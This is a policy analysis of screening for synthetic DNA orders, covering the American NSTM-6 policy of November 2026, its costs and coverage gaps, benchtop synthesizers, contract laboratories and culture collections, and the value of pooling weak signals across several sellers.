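A customer who wants a particular gene sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. The supplier can therefore compare the order with the genes of known pathogens before making the DNA, which is called sequence screening. Customer screening checks who placed the order and whether they have a legitimate use for it.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. In 2002, researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically, which made the possibility of misuse hard to ignore. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*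 (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as of July 2026, no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers.

### Why an order says something about intent

How much a purchase reveals depends on how much more common it is among dangerous people than among everyone else:

strength of evidence = share of dangerous people who make the purchase / share of harmless customers who make it

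A purchase multiplies the odds that a customer is dangerous by a factor: the share of dangerous people who would make that purchase, divided by the share of harmless customers who do. Nearly every biology laboratory buys gloves, so for gloves the factor is about 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose that half of the people trying to make a biological weapon would order a sequence from a dangerous pathogen, and that one in 100 ordinary DNA customers does. The factor is then 50. Suppose also that 60% of those dangerous buyers have no relevant employer or published work, compared with 2% of the harmless customers who order such sequences. That adds a second factor of 30, and together the two multiply the odds by 1,500. A customer whose chance of being dangerous started at one in a million now has a chance of about one in 670.

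These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But almost everyone flagged by sequence alone would be innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need genes from dangerous pathogens. Checking the sequence is mainly useful for deciding which customers to ask for an explanation. The explanation then adds a lot because it draws on information separate from the sequence.

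This reasoning fails for a dangerous buyer who really does work on the virus, because both checks would give the same result as for an honest colleague. Customer screening is better at stopping a novice at home than a corrupt expert. Fortunately, an offline AI model would improve the novice's abilities most.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a scientist at a small vaccine company wants a gene from a virus on a government control list. When the company opens an account, the supplier verifies the company's identity and basic legitimacy. This typically includes comparing names with official watchlists, confirming that the scientist works for the company, and asking what the research is for. When the order arrives, the supplier checks the delivery address and payment method, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*.

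Software then compares the order with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Screening State of Play*, based on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, finds that companies use several official lists, including American and European export controls. If the best match for an order is a sequence of concern, the software flags it for a human reviewer.

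Most orders presumably go straight to production, but the order for the vaccine gene goes to a reviewer. The reviewer looks for papers and patents that would explain why this company needs the gene, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. An order from abroad may also need an export licence. If the scientist has never published on the virus, but two colleagues have and the company can produce its biosafety approval, the reviewer would probably release the order. If the company could not explain what the gene was for, the reviewer should refuse the order. Under the new American policy, the supplier would have to report any concern it could not resolve and keep the records for at least eight years.

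The scientist's other orders, for harmless genes, would get much less attention. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, international and industry standards and finds that they share this tiered approach. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but they should investigate the customer's legitimacy and intended use only when an order includes a sequence of concern. This keeps costs down and spares most researchers from having to explain their work to suppliers.

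Order screening depends on a supplier making the DNA and shipping it. A benchtop synthesizer makes it in the buyer's laboratory, so the check has to happen inside the machine.

### What the tests have measured

Tests of screening measure different parts of this process, and a good result for one part may be weak evidence about the whole. Suppose software flags 95% of dangerous orders and reviewers refuse 80% of those, so the supplier stops 76% of dangerous orders. Improving the software to flag 99% would raise that only to 79%, while instead improving the reviewers to refuse 95% would raise it to 90%.

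Most published work is on software, partly because AI can now design new proteins. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that policies based on lists of known sequences may quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to generate sequences the lists miss. It cites a 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues on strengthening screening against AI protein design tools.

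Developers have since updated their software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently patched programs on AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. Two detected them robustly without further changes and exceeded the American framework's standard at the time. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, still considers it urgent to develop other approaches because AI design tools keep changing. The test covered only the software, not whether suppliers had installed the latest version or how their staff would respond to a flagged order.

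For several years, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has been developing benchmarks for screening software. These also test the software rather than the supplier. Because every developer faces the same test, customers and regulators can compare products. Mehta and Hopkins argue that without validated measurements like these, a legal duty to screen could become a compliance exercise with little security value. They also think that a standard based on what software can detect will last longer than a fixed list, which seems right as long as NIST keeps making the test harder.

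Acelas and colleagues tested five AI models on part of the customer check. They gave the models the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with an imaginary order for a sequence of concern, and asked the models to verify details such as the person's employer and email address, search sanctions lists and find relevant published work. Two people with customer screening experience did the same. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, correctly decided whether to raise a flag 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the people. With only 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points.

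The people may have done worse than a supplier's trained staff would. They had helped write the study and had no specific training for the task, while the study team had refined the AI's instructions over several rounds. The 41 researchers being checked all had a public record, which made them easier to verify than the students and technicians who place many real orders.

Nobody in the main test was trying to deceive anyone, so the 90.2% is also not a detection rate for dangerous buyers. In a small additional test with one fabricated customer, the AI systems noticed most of the warning signs, but eight of the ten configurations got an important one wrong. Acelas and colleagues conclude that a person should make the final decision, and the main results support using AI only to gather information.

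Only a staged purchase tests a supplier's whole process. The best-known early example is from 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a buyer it had not adequately vetted. Mehta and Hopkins count this among the episodes that confirmed that existing safeguards were weak. One purchase can prove that a failure is possible but not how common it is, and the software and the industry have changed a great deal in the twenty years since. Determined buyers can still get past screening, however.

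As with explosives precursors, regular staged purchases from a random sample of suppliers would fill the gap. They would be much more informative than another software benchmark because they would include the effects of old software, tired reviewers and commercial pressure to ship. If inspectors placed 100 test orders and suppliers stopped 90, the true detection rate for that kind of order would probably be between about 83% and 94%.

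### What screening costs

Checking a customer costs more than checking a sequence because it takes somebody's time. Acelas and colleagues cite estimates by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, that for an order of gene-length DNA, the sequence check costs about £0.10 and the customer check £0.95. For an order that the software has flagged, the sequence check costs £0.53 and the customer check £73. If nearly all of the spending on customer checks goes on flagged orders, these figures imply that the software flags about 1.3% of orders.

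AI could reduce some of the time and cost of screening customers. In the 41-profile test, a person working alone took 15.6 minutes per customer and cost $14.04. Gemini's report and a human review of it took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, of which about $1.08 paid for the reviewer. At those rates, a supplier with 10,000 flagged customers a year would save about $129,000.

The saving covers only the first look at a flagged customer, not the cost of setting up the system or of writing to customers for more documents, which is presumably a large part of the £73. AI might eventually do some of that work too. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because one of them works for Aclid, which builds screening software for DNA suppliers. But the time saving is so large that even a much less favourable test would probably still show a saving.

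Estimates of the benefits are far less certain. In *Competitive Compliance*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British analysis, done with standard government cost-benefit methods, that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain. They expect broadly similar results in the United States.

Any such ratio rests on assumptions about a disaster that has never happened:

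benefit per £1 = yearly chance of a disaster × damage × share of the risk that screening removes / yearly cost of screening

Suppose that screening costs £10 million a year and halves the risk of a disaster that would cause £100 billion of damage. Screening pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is at least one in 5,000. No historical record can show whether the true chance is one in 500 or one in 50,000, and the ratio of benefit to cost would be a hundred times higher in the first case.

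The British figure of £3.50 in benefits per £1 spent on screening depends on the assumed chance of a disaster. If the benefits rise in proportion to that chance, screening would still break even at 29% of the assumed value. That leaves some margin for error, but a small one, since the assumed chance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The case for screening is therefore mainly that it insures against a very large loss.

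RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) gives a higher ratio, of about €6 in avoided losses for every €1 spent on mandatory screening. Its model covers ten years and includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks, disruption to research, and attempts to buy from suppliers outside the EU. RAND estimates the benefits of three policies:

| European policy | Estimated benefit per year |
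|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening throughout the EU | €4.6 billion |

The six-to-one ratio of benefits to costs implies that mandatory screening costs between €770 million and €920 million a year, depending on whether the €4.6 billion benefit is counted before or after subtracting costs. That seems very high for an industry that can check a sequence for pennies, and RAND calls its cost estimates highly conservative. If the true costs are lower, the ratio would be higher.

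The differences between the policies are more useful than the totals, because all three estimates rest on similar assumptions about how likely a disaster is. A condition on funding provides only about a quarter of the benefit of a mandate, because a mandate's wider coverage detects and deters more buyers and leaves fewer sellers unscreened. Sentinel Bio's model of coverage shows the same pattern, but the two results are not fully independent, because Sentinel Bio also commissioned the European study.

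### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in an executive order by President Trump. The policy is a condition on funding, like the middle option in RAND's model. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including through a subcontract or similar arrangement, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.

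To qualify, according to NTI, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a service or program that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers, machine manufacturers and resellers can meet these requirements individually or jointly, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations.

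The main change from the 2024 framework is that suppliers' own declarations are no longer enough. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary. The tests of suppliers could provide the missing evidence about how well the whole process works, especially if NIST publishes the overall pass rate.

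Under the older framework, suppliers were supposed to report suspicious orders themselves. The new direct reports from screeners remove a supplier's temptation to protect a customer or avoid trouble. The number of reports depends on when screeners send them. If they report every match, and about 1.3% of orders match, a million orders would produce 13,000 reports, nearly all about vaccine developers and other honest researchers. If they report only after the customer has failed to explain the order, there might be a few hundred at most. NIST is to standardise the timing and procedures, which may determine whether anyone can read the reports properly.

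The penalties fall mainly on research institutions. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. They may also become overcautious, as banks have, and make researchers get approval for harmless purchases.

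The eight-year retention period is much longer than the 18 months that European sellers keep records of explosives precursors. Frozen DNA lasts a long time and a weapon project may take years, so an investigator could easily need the record of an old order. If the records include the sequence, a screener could also rescreen past orders with improved software and find one that an earlier version missed. The records could reveal a company's research plans, although encrypted screening can reduce the number of people who see a sequence.

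The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, which brings it into full force in October 2027.

### Who the policy leaves out

NSTM-6 does not bind private companies or individuals who take no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States is not federally funded. A lone weapon-maker is very unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the duty to use a certified supplier does not directly constrain that person. The 75% of research that is federally funded therefore doesn't measure how much of the danger the policy covers.

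The policy can stop such a buyer only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers also screen everyone else's. NTI says suppliers may do this but are not required to. The policy calls on agencies to implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it includes no means of enforcing this.

Once a company has connected its ordering system to a verified screener, putting private orders through the same software costs very little and might even be less trouble than separating them. Following up on a flagged private customer is more expensive, so a supplier with a small profit margin might screen every sequence but investigate private customers less carefully, or refuse the doubtful ones. Refusal would be fairly safe for the public but hard on small companies and amateur biologists. Suppliers with only private customers have much less reason to screen at all.

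Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic about the policy's indirect effects, and think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business must meet American standards. But Mehta and Hopkins were arguing for regulating the whole American market, and a rule that covers only federal grantees will have less influence.

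Coverage is also uneven outside the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a publicly identifiable screening mechanism. Many suppliers operate in countries where governments have not considered screening. The figure probably understates actual screening, since a company can screen without advertising it, and counting companies gives small suppliers the same weight as large ones. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening, even though China has no national screening policy.

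Under NSTM-6, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish the American list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program. Dangerous buyers will be able to read it too, but a company's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it does not screen orders, because a supplier with no federally funded customers has little need for certification.

### Bills in Congress and plans abroad

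Several governments are considering rules that would bind suppliers themselves.

| Measure | Who it covers | Binding | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6, United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Yes, as a condition of funding | Full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741, US Senate | Private-sector orders as well | If enacted | Introduced in January 2026 |
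| H.R. 10197, US House | DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | If enacted | Introduced in August 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | If adopted | Proposed in December 2025 |
| British screening guidance | Everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA | No | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private-sector suppliers | If enacted | Stalled by mid-2026 |

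Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, and say it proposes a concrete way to enforce the requirement. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the House bill, also bipartisan, went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed screening laws.

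NTI sees strengths in both federal bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. It says the combined law should apply to every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. NTI wants the Department of Commerce to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST to test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. It hopes to see the law enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would need to reintroduce it.

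A law would also be more durable than NSTM-6, which a later president can withdraw. The status of the 2024 framework became uncertain when President Trump revoked the executive order by President Biden that it depended on. A supplier deciding whether to spend money on screening would reasonably want to know that the rule will still exist in five years.

The EU proposal is stricter in some ways than anything in force. Suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" would have to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need, and member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Because each member state would enforce the rules itself, inspections could be as uneven as those that weakened the European rules on explosives precursors, although large suppliers should take a fine of that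 size seriously.

Britain has so far relied on guidance. The science and technology department's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects and invites advice on future measures. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the department had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its cost-benefit analysis of a mandate (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). New Zealand's bill would create a mandate, but the coalition government could not agree on the bill's much broader provisions for genetically modified organisms. That dispute had little to do with screening, which would probably have had a better chance in a separate bill.

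### Supporters and critics of a mandate

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to a statement by one of the organisers, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

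The DNA manufacturers' support is the most informative because they would have to do the screening. Companies seldom ask for more regulation, but manufacturers that already screen lose business to competitors that don't, and a mandate would end that disadvantage. AI companies have an interest too, because if suppliers control access to DNA, a model that reveals too much about biology does less damage and its developer may face less public pressure. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the signatories' agreement is still notable because their interests differ.

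A mandate could also favour large companies over small ones. Mehta and Hopkins raise this as a risk of regulatory capture, where established firms shape rules to keep out competitors. Franz and colleagues reply that uniform standards would put all suppliers on the same footing, and that free, open-source screening software has already reduced the cost of complying. The software makes it cheaper to check sequences, but checking customers still takes staff time, and a small supplier has fewer orders over which to spread that cost. A shared screening service that charges per order would help small suppliers more.

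Scientists mostly welcomed NSTM-6, but with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing a news report in *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said NSTM-6 would make misuse harder, but he thought some of the wording was vague and regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen everyone.

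Money is a more immediate concern. NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers within a year, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy noted that NIST has a lot to do in that time and may not get the money. If it falls behind, the government would have to delay the policy, leave laboratories with too few certified suppliers, or certify suppliers without proper tests. That last option would be the worst, because it would falsely assure laboratories that screening works. Esvelt also expects university biosafety officers to have much more work.

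Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. She said there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. This appears to contradict IFP's assessment that nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. Part of the disagreement may be about which weapons to count. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax programme didn't depend on synthetic DNA, but anthrax does not spread from person to person. Screening covers much more of the danger from engineered pandemics than of the danger from biological attacks in general.

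Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary, but calls it only one of many tools and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also work against natural outbreaks. But screening costs far less than preparing a country's hospitals for a pandemic, so abandoning it would free very little money.

### Whether screening will keep working

Some supporters of screening have raised doubts about its future. On 6 November, the day after celebrating NSTM-6 as a big step forward, Monrad and colleagues wrote that there could come a time when screening "becomes less robust than we previously hoped". Sentinel Bio, which funds screening, would then be prepared to give less priority to measures it has long championed. It has little to gain from saying this, so its doubt deserves more weight than the same doubt from an opponent.

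Monrad and colleagues attribute the change partly to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision and may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. The researchers are still optimistic that new software and policy can keep up, and think screening could make the DNA supply far more secure than it has ever been. Horvitz's results support some of that optimism, since developers improved their programs against AI-altered proteins. But a defence that needs constant updates depends on every supplier installing them, and a supplier with old software may look no different from one that is up to date.

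The rules also have to keep up with technical advances. NSTM-6 requires a review at least every four years, and NTI recommends a review every two years under a future law, but technical advances within six months forced Monrad and colleagues to revise their strategy. NIST can probably revise its list and algorithm between reviews, so its staff and funding matter more than the date of the next policy.

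Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other points in the supply chain, beginning with research services, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. Signs of misuse from several of these sources could reveal a project even if the DNA supplier saw nothing wrong with the order.

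## Laboratory equipment, common supplies and contract laboratories

Besides DNA, a person who wants to make a biological weapon needs a place to work, equipment, supplies for growing cells or microbes, and either laboratory skills or someone to hire who has them. Most of these things come from sellers, so a government could extend purchase monitoring to any of them, but it would probably learn very little from monitoring most of them.

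### Why DNA ranked above everything else

Sentinel Bio's comparison of more than 200 intervention points took several months. It built on earlier work by RAND and involved a biosecurity consultancy and three research contractors. According to IFP, synthetic DNA ranked first because most routes require it, buyers can't easily replace it, and buying it reveals something about the buyer's intentions.

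Other inputs tend to fail on at least one of these criteria. Some specialised laboratory animals are useful only for work on particular pathogens, so controlling them would not affect most routes to a weapon. Dangerous projects need pipettes and petri dishes, but so do legitimate laboratories, so buying them is almost no evidence of a dangerous project. Hobby biologists already make their own versions of some common supplies, so refusing to sell these would achieve little. Gene-length DNA is much harder to make because it requires sophisticated chemistry or enzymes and careful quality control. About 70% of the companies that supply it are in China (33%), the United States (25%) and the European Union (11%).

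A simple formula shows why an input has to do well on all three criteria. Let n be the share of dangerous people who need the input, d the share of those whom the seller's check flags, and k the share of those flagged who would have no alternative if the seller refused. Then:

share of dangerous people stopped by refusals = n × d × k

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | n | d | k | Stopped by refusals |
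|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Specialised laboratory animals | 10% | 80% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Common equipment | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

Sellers can also report buyers to the police, which may stop even someone who has an alternative. If every report led to an arrest, k would not matter. The control on animals would then stop 8% of dangerous people and the control on equipment 5%, still far fewer than the control on DNA would stop.

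The 5% for common equipment would be hard to raise. Dangerous and harmless customers buy the same centrifuge and can give the same reasons for wanting it, so a shop could flag more of the dangerous ones only by flagging more of the harmless ones too.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. IFP says sellers could in theory screen customers for any product, and estimates that an AI can gather the information for about $0.20 per customer if no person reviews it. With human review, the check costs $1.18. That is at most 1.7% of the price of a typical gene order, which IFP puts at $70 to $210, but it would add 12% to the price of a $10 box of gloves. Even if the check were free, confirming that a glove buyer is a dental nurse would do almost nothing to help find a weapon-maker.

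Licensing common equipment would have the same weakness and cost more. If 500,000 people and businesses a year needed a licence, and each application took an official one hour, the office would need about 280 staff. Licensing a specialised machine with 2,000 buyers a year would take one or two staff, who could spend longer on each application.

The ranking covers only engineered pandemic pathogens, and a comparison for toxins or chemical weapons could well produce a different order. It also relies on expert judgement, since there are no records of successful attacks of this kind. But the reasons for excluding common equipment are simple enough that a different group of experts would probably have reached the same conclusion.

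### What the Reedley and Las Vegas laboratories suggest

The illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, and the suspected second site in Las Vegas are the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone notices when a hidden laboratory is being equipped. The sale of one of the refrigerators would have looked ordinary to the shop, so the shop had no reason to report it and an official would have had no reason to read such a report.

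If any of the thousands of vials of biological material in Reedley came from a commercial supplier, that supplier was in a much better position than a seller of equipment or common supplies to ask who the customer was and what the material was for.

More purchase records might not have helped much, since officials were slow to follow up on the possible links to Las Vegas they already knew about. The two sites also can't show whether purchase checks would stop an attacker, because an illegal laboratory isn't proof that anyone there meant to make a weapon.

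### Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory

Among laboratory equipment, the benchtop nucleic acid synthesizer deserves special attention. It fits on an ordinary workbench, and chemical versions have existed since the 1980s. Newer machines use enzymes, which avoids the need for hazardous chemicals, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that they can make pieces more than twice as long as chemical machines can.

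A supplier of mail-order DNA can check every sequence a laboratory orders, but the manufacturer of a DNA synthesis machine can check the customer once, at the time of sale, and may never learn what the machine makes. New employees may start using it, and the owner may eventually sell it. NTI warns that these machines could disrupt the centralised market on which today's screening depends.

There are still few of the newer machines, and the pieces they make are short. The Arms Control Association also acknowledges that making a biological weapon remains difficult and requires extensive expertise, so its claim that the newer machines raise the risk "to an unprecedented level" seems too strong for those now in use. However, Monrad and colleagues report new techniques for assembling longer sequences, which make the short length less of a safeguard. The small number of machines is also a good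 reason to act soon. IFP expects that working with manufacturers now will be orders of magnitude easier than modifying thousands of machines later.

NTI explains that NSTM-6, the American policy of November 2026, requires a new DNA synthesiser to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of the machine. In the simplest arrangement, the user enters a sequence, the machine sends it to the screener, and the screener compares it with the sequences of concern. The machine makes the DNA only if the screener approves the job.

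This restores most of what is lost when a laboratory stops ordering by post. The check applies to each job, so it still works when the user is a new employee or a later owner. It can also lead to a report, because the screener learns of attempts that the machine blocks.

Some laboratories will not want to connect their machines to the internet, perhaps because they work on confidential products. NSTM-6 permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, and IFP says modern cryptography makes screening possible even on a machine that is never connected. But an offline machine will keep using an old list of sequences unless somebody updates it. And if it refuses a job without telling anyone, the user can try something else. Refusals of this kind did little in the earlier calculations.

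The owner also has physical access to the machine, possibly for many years, whereas a customer who orders by post never gets near the supplier's computers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* expects it to be difficult to keep the checks tamper-proof. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* analyzes the problem using STRIDE, a method security engineers use to identify threats such as tampering and impersonation, and proposes technical protections. IFP has also suggested that a machine should need a security certificate before it can be sold, much as a medical device has to meet legal standards.

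Certification would be worth having, but the standard will need to rise over time. An offline AI model that can explain biology can probably also help its user attack software, so a novice who can't break a lock today may be able to in two years.

### Machines already sold

The requirement to refuse unauthorised jobs covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 王, objects that the many machines already in laboratories can still be misused. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to.

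How much this matters depends on how long the machines last. Suppose 1,000 machines without a lock are in use, laboratories retire 10% of them each year, and every replacement has a lock. After five years, 590 of the old machines would remain, and after ten years, 349. If a generous trade-in programme also removed a quarter of those still in use each year, only 140 would remain after five years. A government could pay for such a programme fairly cheaply while the number of machines is small, and it would be odd to leave trade-ins to manufacturers' goodwill after requiring so much of new machines.

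The 2024 framework was meant to cover older machines by controlling their supplies. According to a guide for manufacturers from the Center for Health Security (2024), companies were to track the legitimate use of their machines, including after a transfer to a new user, and to sell proprietary reagents, the chemicals a particular machine needs, only to legitimate customers. The limit on reagent sales applied even to people who had bought their machines before the framework existed.

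Reagent orders are a good time to check customers because machine owners have to keep buying reagents. A customer who acquired a machine without being questioned would face questions at the next reagent order, and a manufacturer that received an order from an unfamiliar address would know that the machine had probably changed hands. The check works only for reagents sold exclusively by the manufacturer, and it verifies the customer but does not reveal what the machine makes. Even so, it is one of the few measures that could cover existing machines without modifying them.

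The Arms Control Association proposes that owners report every resale or transfer to a government agency. The burden would be small because most laboratories rarely if ever sell such a machine. An owner who wanted to hide a sale would not report it, but reports from honest owners would still help investigators trace machines. Investigators could also use the manufacturer's reagent records to find some unreported sales.

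Imposing these duties on everyone would probably require a new law. In an undated answer about its earlier voluntary guidance, the American health department's preparedness office said the government lacked authority to regulate the sale, use or transfer of most benchtop machines (ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*). NSTM-6 instead attaches conditions to federal research money, so it does not bind a private buyer.

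The policy may still influence private sales of machines more than private orders for DNA. A DNA supplier can easily screen one customer's order and skip the next, but a manufacturer that wants to sell to federally funded customers has to design a machine with a lock. Making a second version without the lock would add costs, and the company might not want to explain who it was for. A manufacturer that sells only to private customers would have no such reason to include the lock.

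Export controls already apply to some machines. The Arms Control Association describes them as the only consistently applied rules for benchtop devices before NSTM-6. The US Commerce Department and the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, both list the more capable machines and some design software. But these controls don't cover domestic sales, and some manufacturers have reported breaking them unwittingly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) finds that enforcement has not kept pace with falling technical barriers.

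Very few people work on any of this. In June 2026, IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody worked full-time on benchtop machines.

### Hiring a laboratory

A contract research organisation carries out experiments for paying customers. An automated or "cloud" laboratory runs experiments using robots that customers instruct over the internet. Both have lawful uses, such as letting a small company test a drug without building its own laboratory.

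Contract laboratories could provide the practical skill that many novices in the Active Site trial lacked even with AI, and somebody who hires one needs little equipment. IFP expects these services to become chokepoints worth securing as they take on more microbiology.

A contract laboratory can learn more about a project than almost any seller of goods. It knows which organism the customer wants to work with and what the experiment is meant to achieve, and it sees the results. The work usually takes long enough for someone to raise a concern before it is finished. If a new customer asks for work on a dangerous virus, the laboratory could verify the customer's employer, ask for evidence that a safety committee had approved the project, and have a scientist judge whether the experiments fit the stated purpose. A company developing a vaccine should be able to pass these checks easily.

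The scientist's judgement is the most valuable of these checks, and automation could remove it. In a traditional laboratory, a technician who finds an experiment strange can mention it to a colleague. If customers send instructions directly to robots, nobody may look at the experiment unless software flags it. An automated laboratory therefore needs something like sequence screening for experiments. This is harder than screening sequences because the danger of an experiment depends on the combination of organism, method and purpose. But an automated laboratory also records every step exactly, which would give investigators an unusually good record.

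Controls on contract laboratories do poorly on one of the criteria that favoured DNA, because a person who is refused can still do the work alone if they have enough skill. The controls would mostly catch people without that skill, who are also the people AI is most likely to turn into potential attackers.

Culture collections, which store microbes and supply them to researchers, are a simpler case because they know exactly what they are selling. No software has to work out whether the product is dangerous, so the seller only has to check that the customer is legitimate and can store it safely. IFP considers live pathogens a chokepoint of comparable importance to synthetic DNA, because someone who already has a pathogen does not need to build one from its sequence. This somewhat weakens the claim that DNA is uniquely important. Screening every DNA order would be a poor use of a country's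 money if it supplied live pathogens carelessly.

Customer checks should be easier at a culture collection than at a DNA supplier. Relatively few people have a good reason to order a dangerous microbe, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. As in DNA screening, the main weakness is that a corrupt employee of a legitimate laboratory would pass the checks.

Researchers have much less evidence about checks at these businesses than about DNA screening, where they have at least tested the software and staged some purchases. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such safeguards effective without obstructing honest researchers. Inspectors could start to find out by posing as customers, as NIST is due to do with DNA suppliers.

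### Combining weak signals from several sellers

A project may look suspicious only to somebody who can see several parts of it. A DNA supplier might release a doubtful order because the customer gave a plausible explanation, without knowing that a contract laboratory had turned the same person away the week before. Monrad and colleagues are "increasingly bullish" about collecting such signals across the supply chain. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND strategy that recommends nine measures, including detecting signs of misuse. The strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, argues for a layered system because AI could enable attackers ranging from individuals to state-backed ones.

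The benefit can be large if the signals come from different kinds of checks. Suppose that 20,000 customers use a DNA supplier, a contract laboratory and a culture collection, and that each business flags half of dangerous customers and 1% of harmless ones. Investigators could examine the flags from one business, everyone with at least one flag, or only people with flags from at least two businesses. If the flags are independent, the results are:

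| Who investigators examine | Dangerous customers found | Harmless customers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged by the DNA supplier | 50% | About 200 |
| Anyone with at least one flag | 88% | About 590 |
| Anyone with at least two flags | 50% | About 6 |

Requiring two flags identifies as many dangerous customers as the DNA supplier does alone, with only about 3% as many false alarms. An office with little time could start with the six people this identifies and then work through the others.

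In reality the flags would not be independent. A company developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus might buy the virus's genes, a live sample and help with experiments from three different businesses, and all three would flag it for the same reason. If a harmless customer flagged by one business had a 10% chance of a flag from each of the others, up to 60 harmless customers would have two flags, which is still far fewer than 200. Investigators could also clear many of these customers once and tell all three businesses, so that the customers did not have to explain themselves each time.

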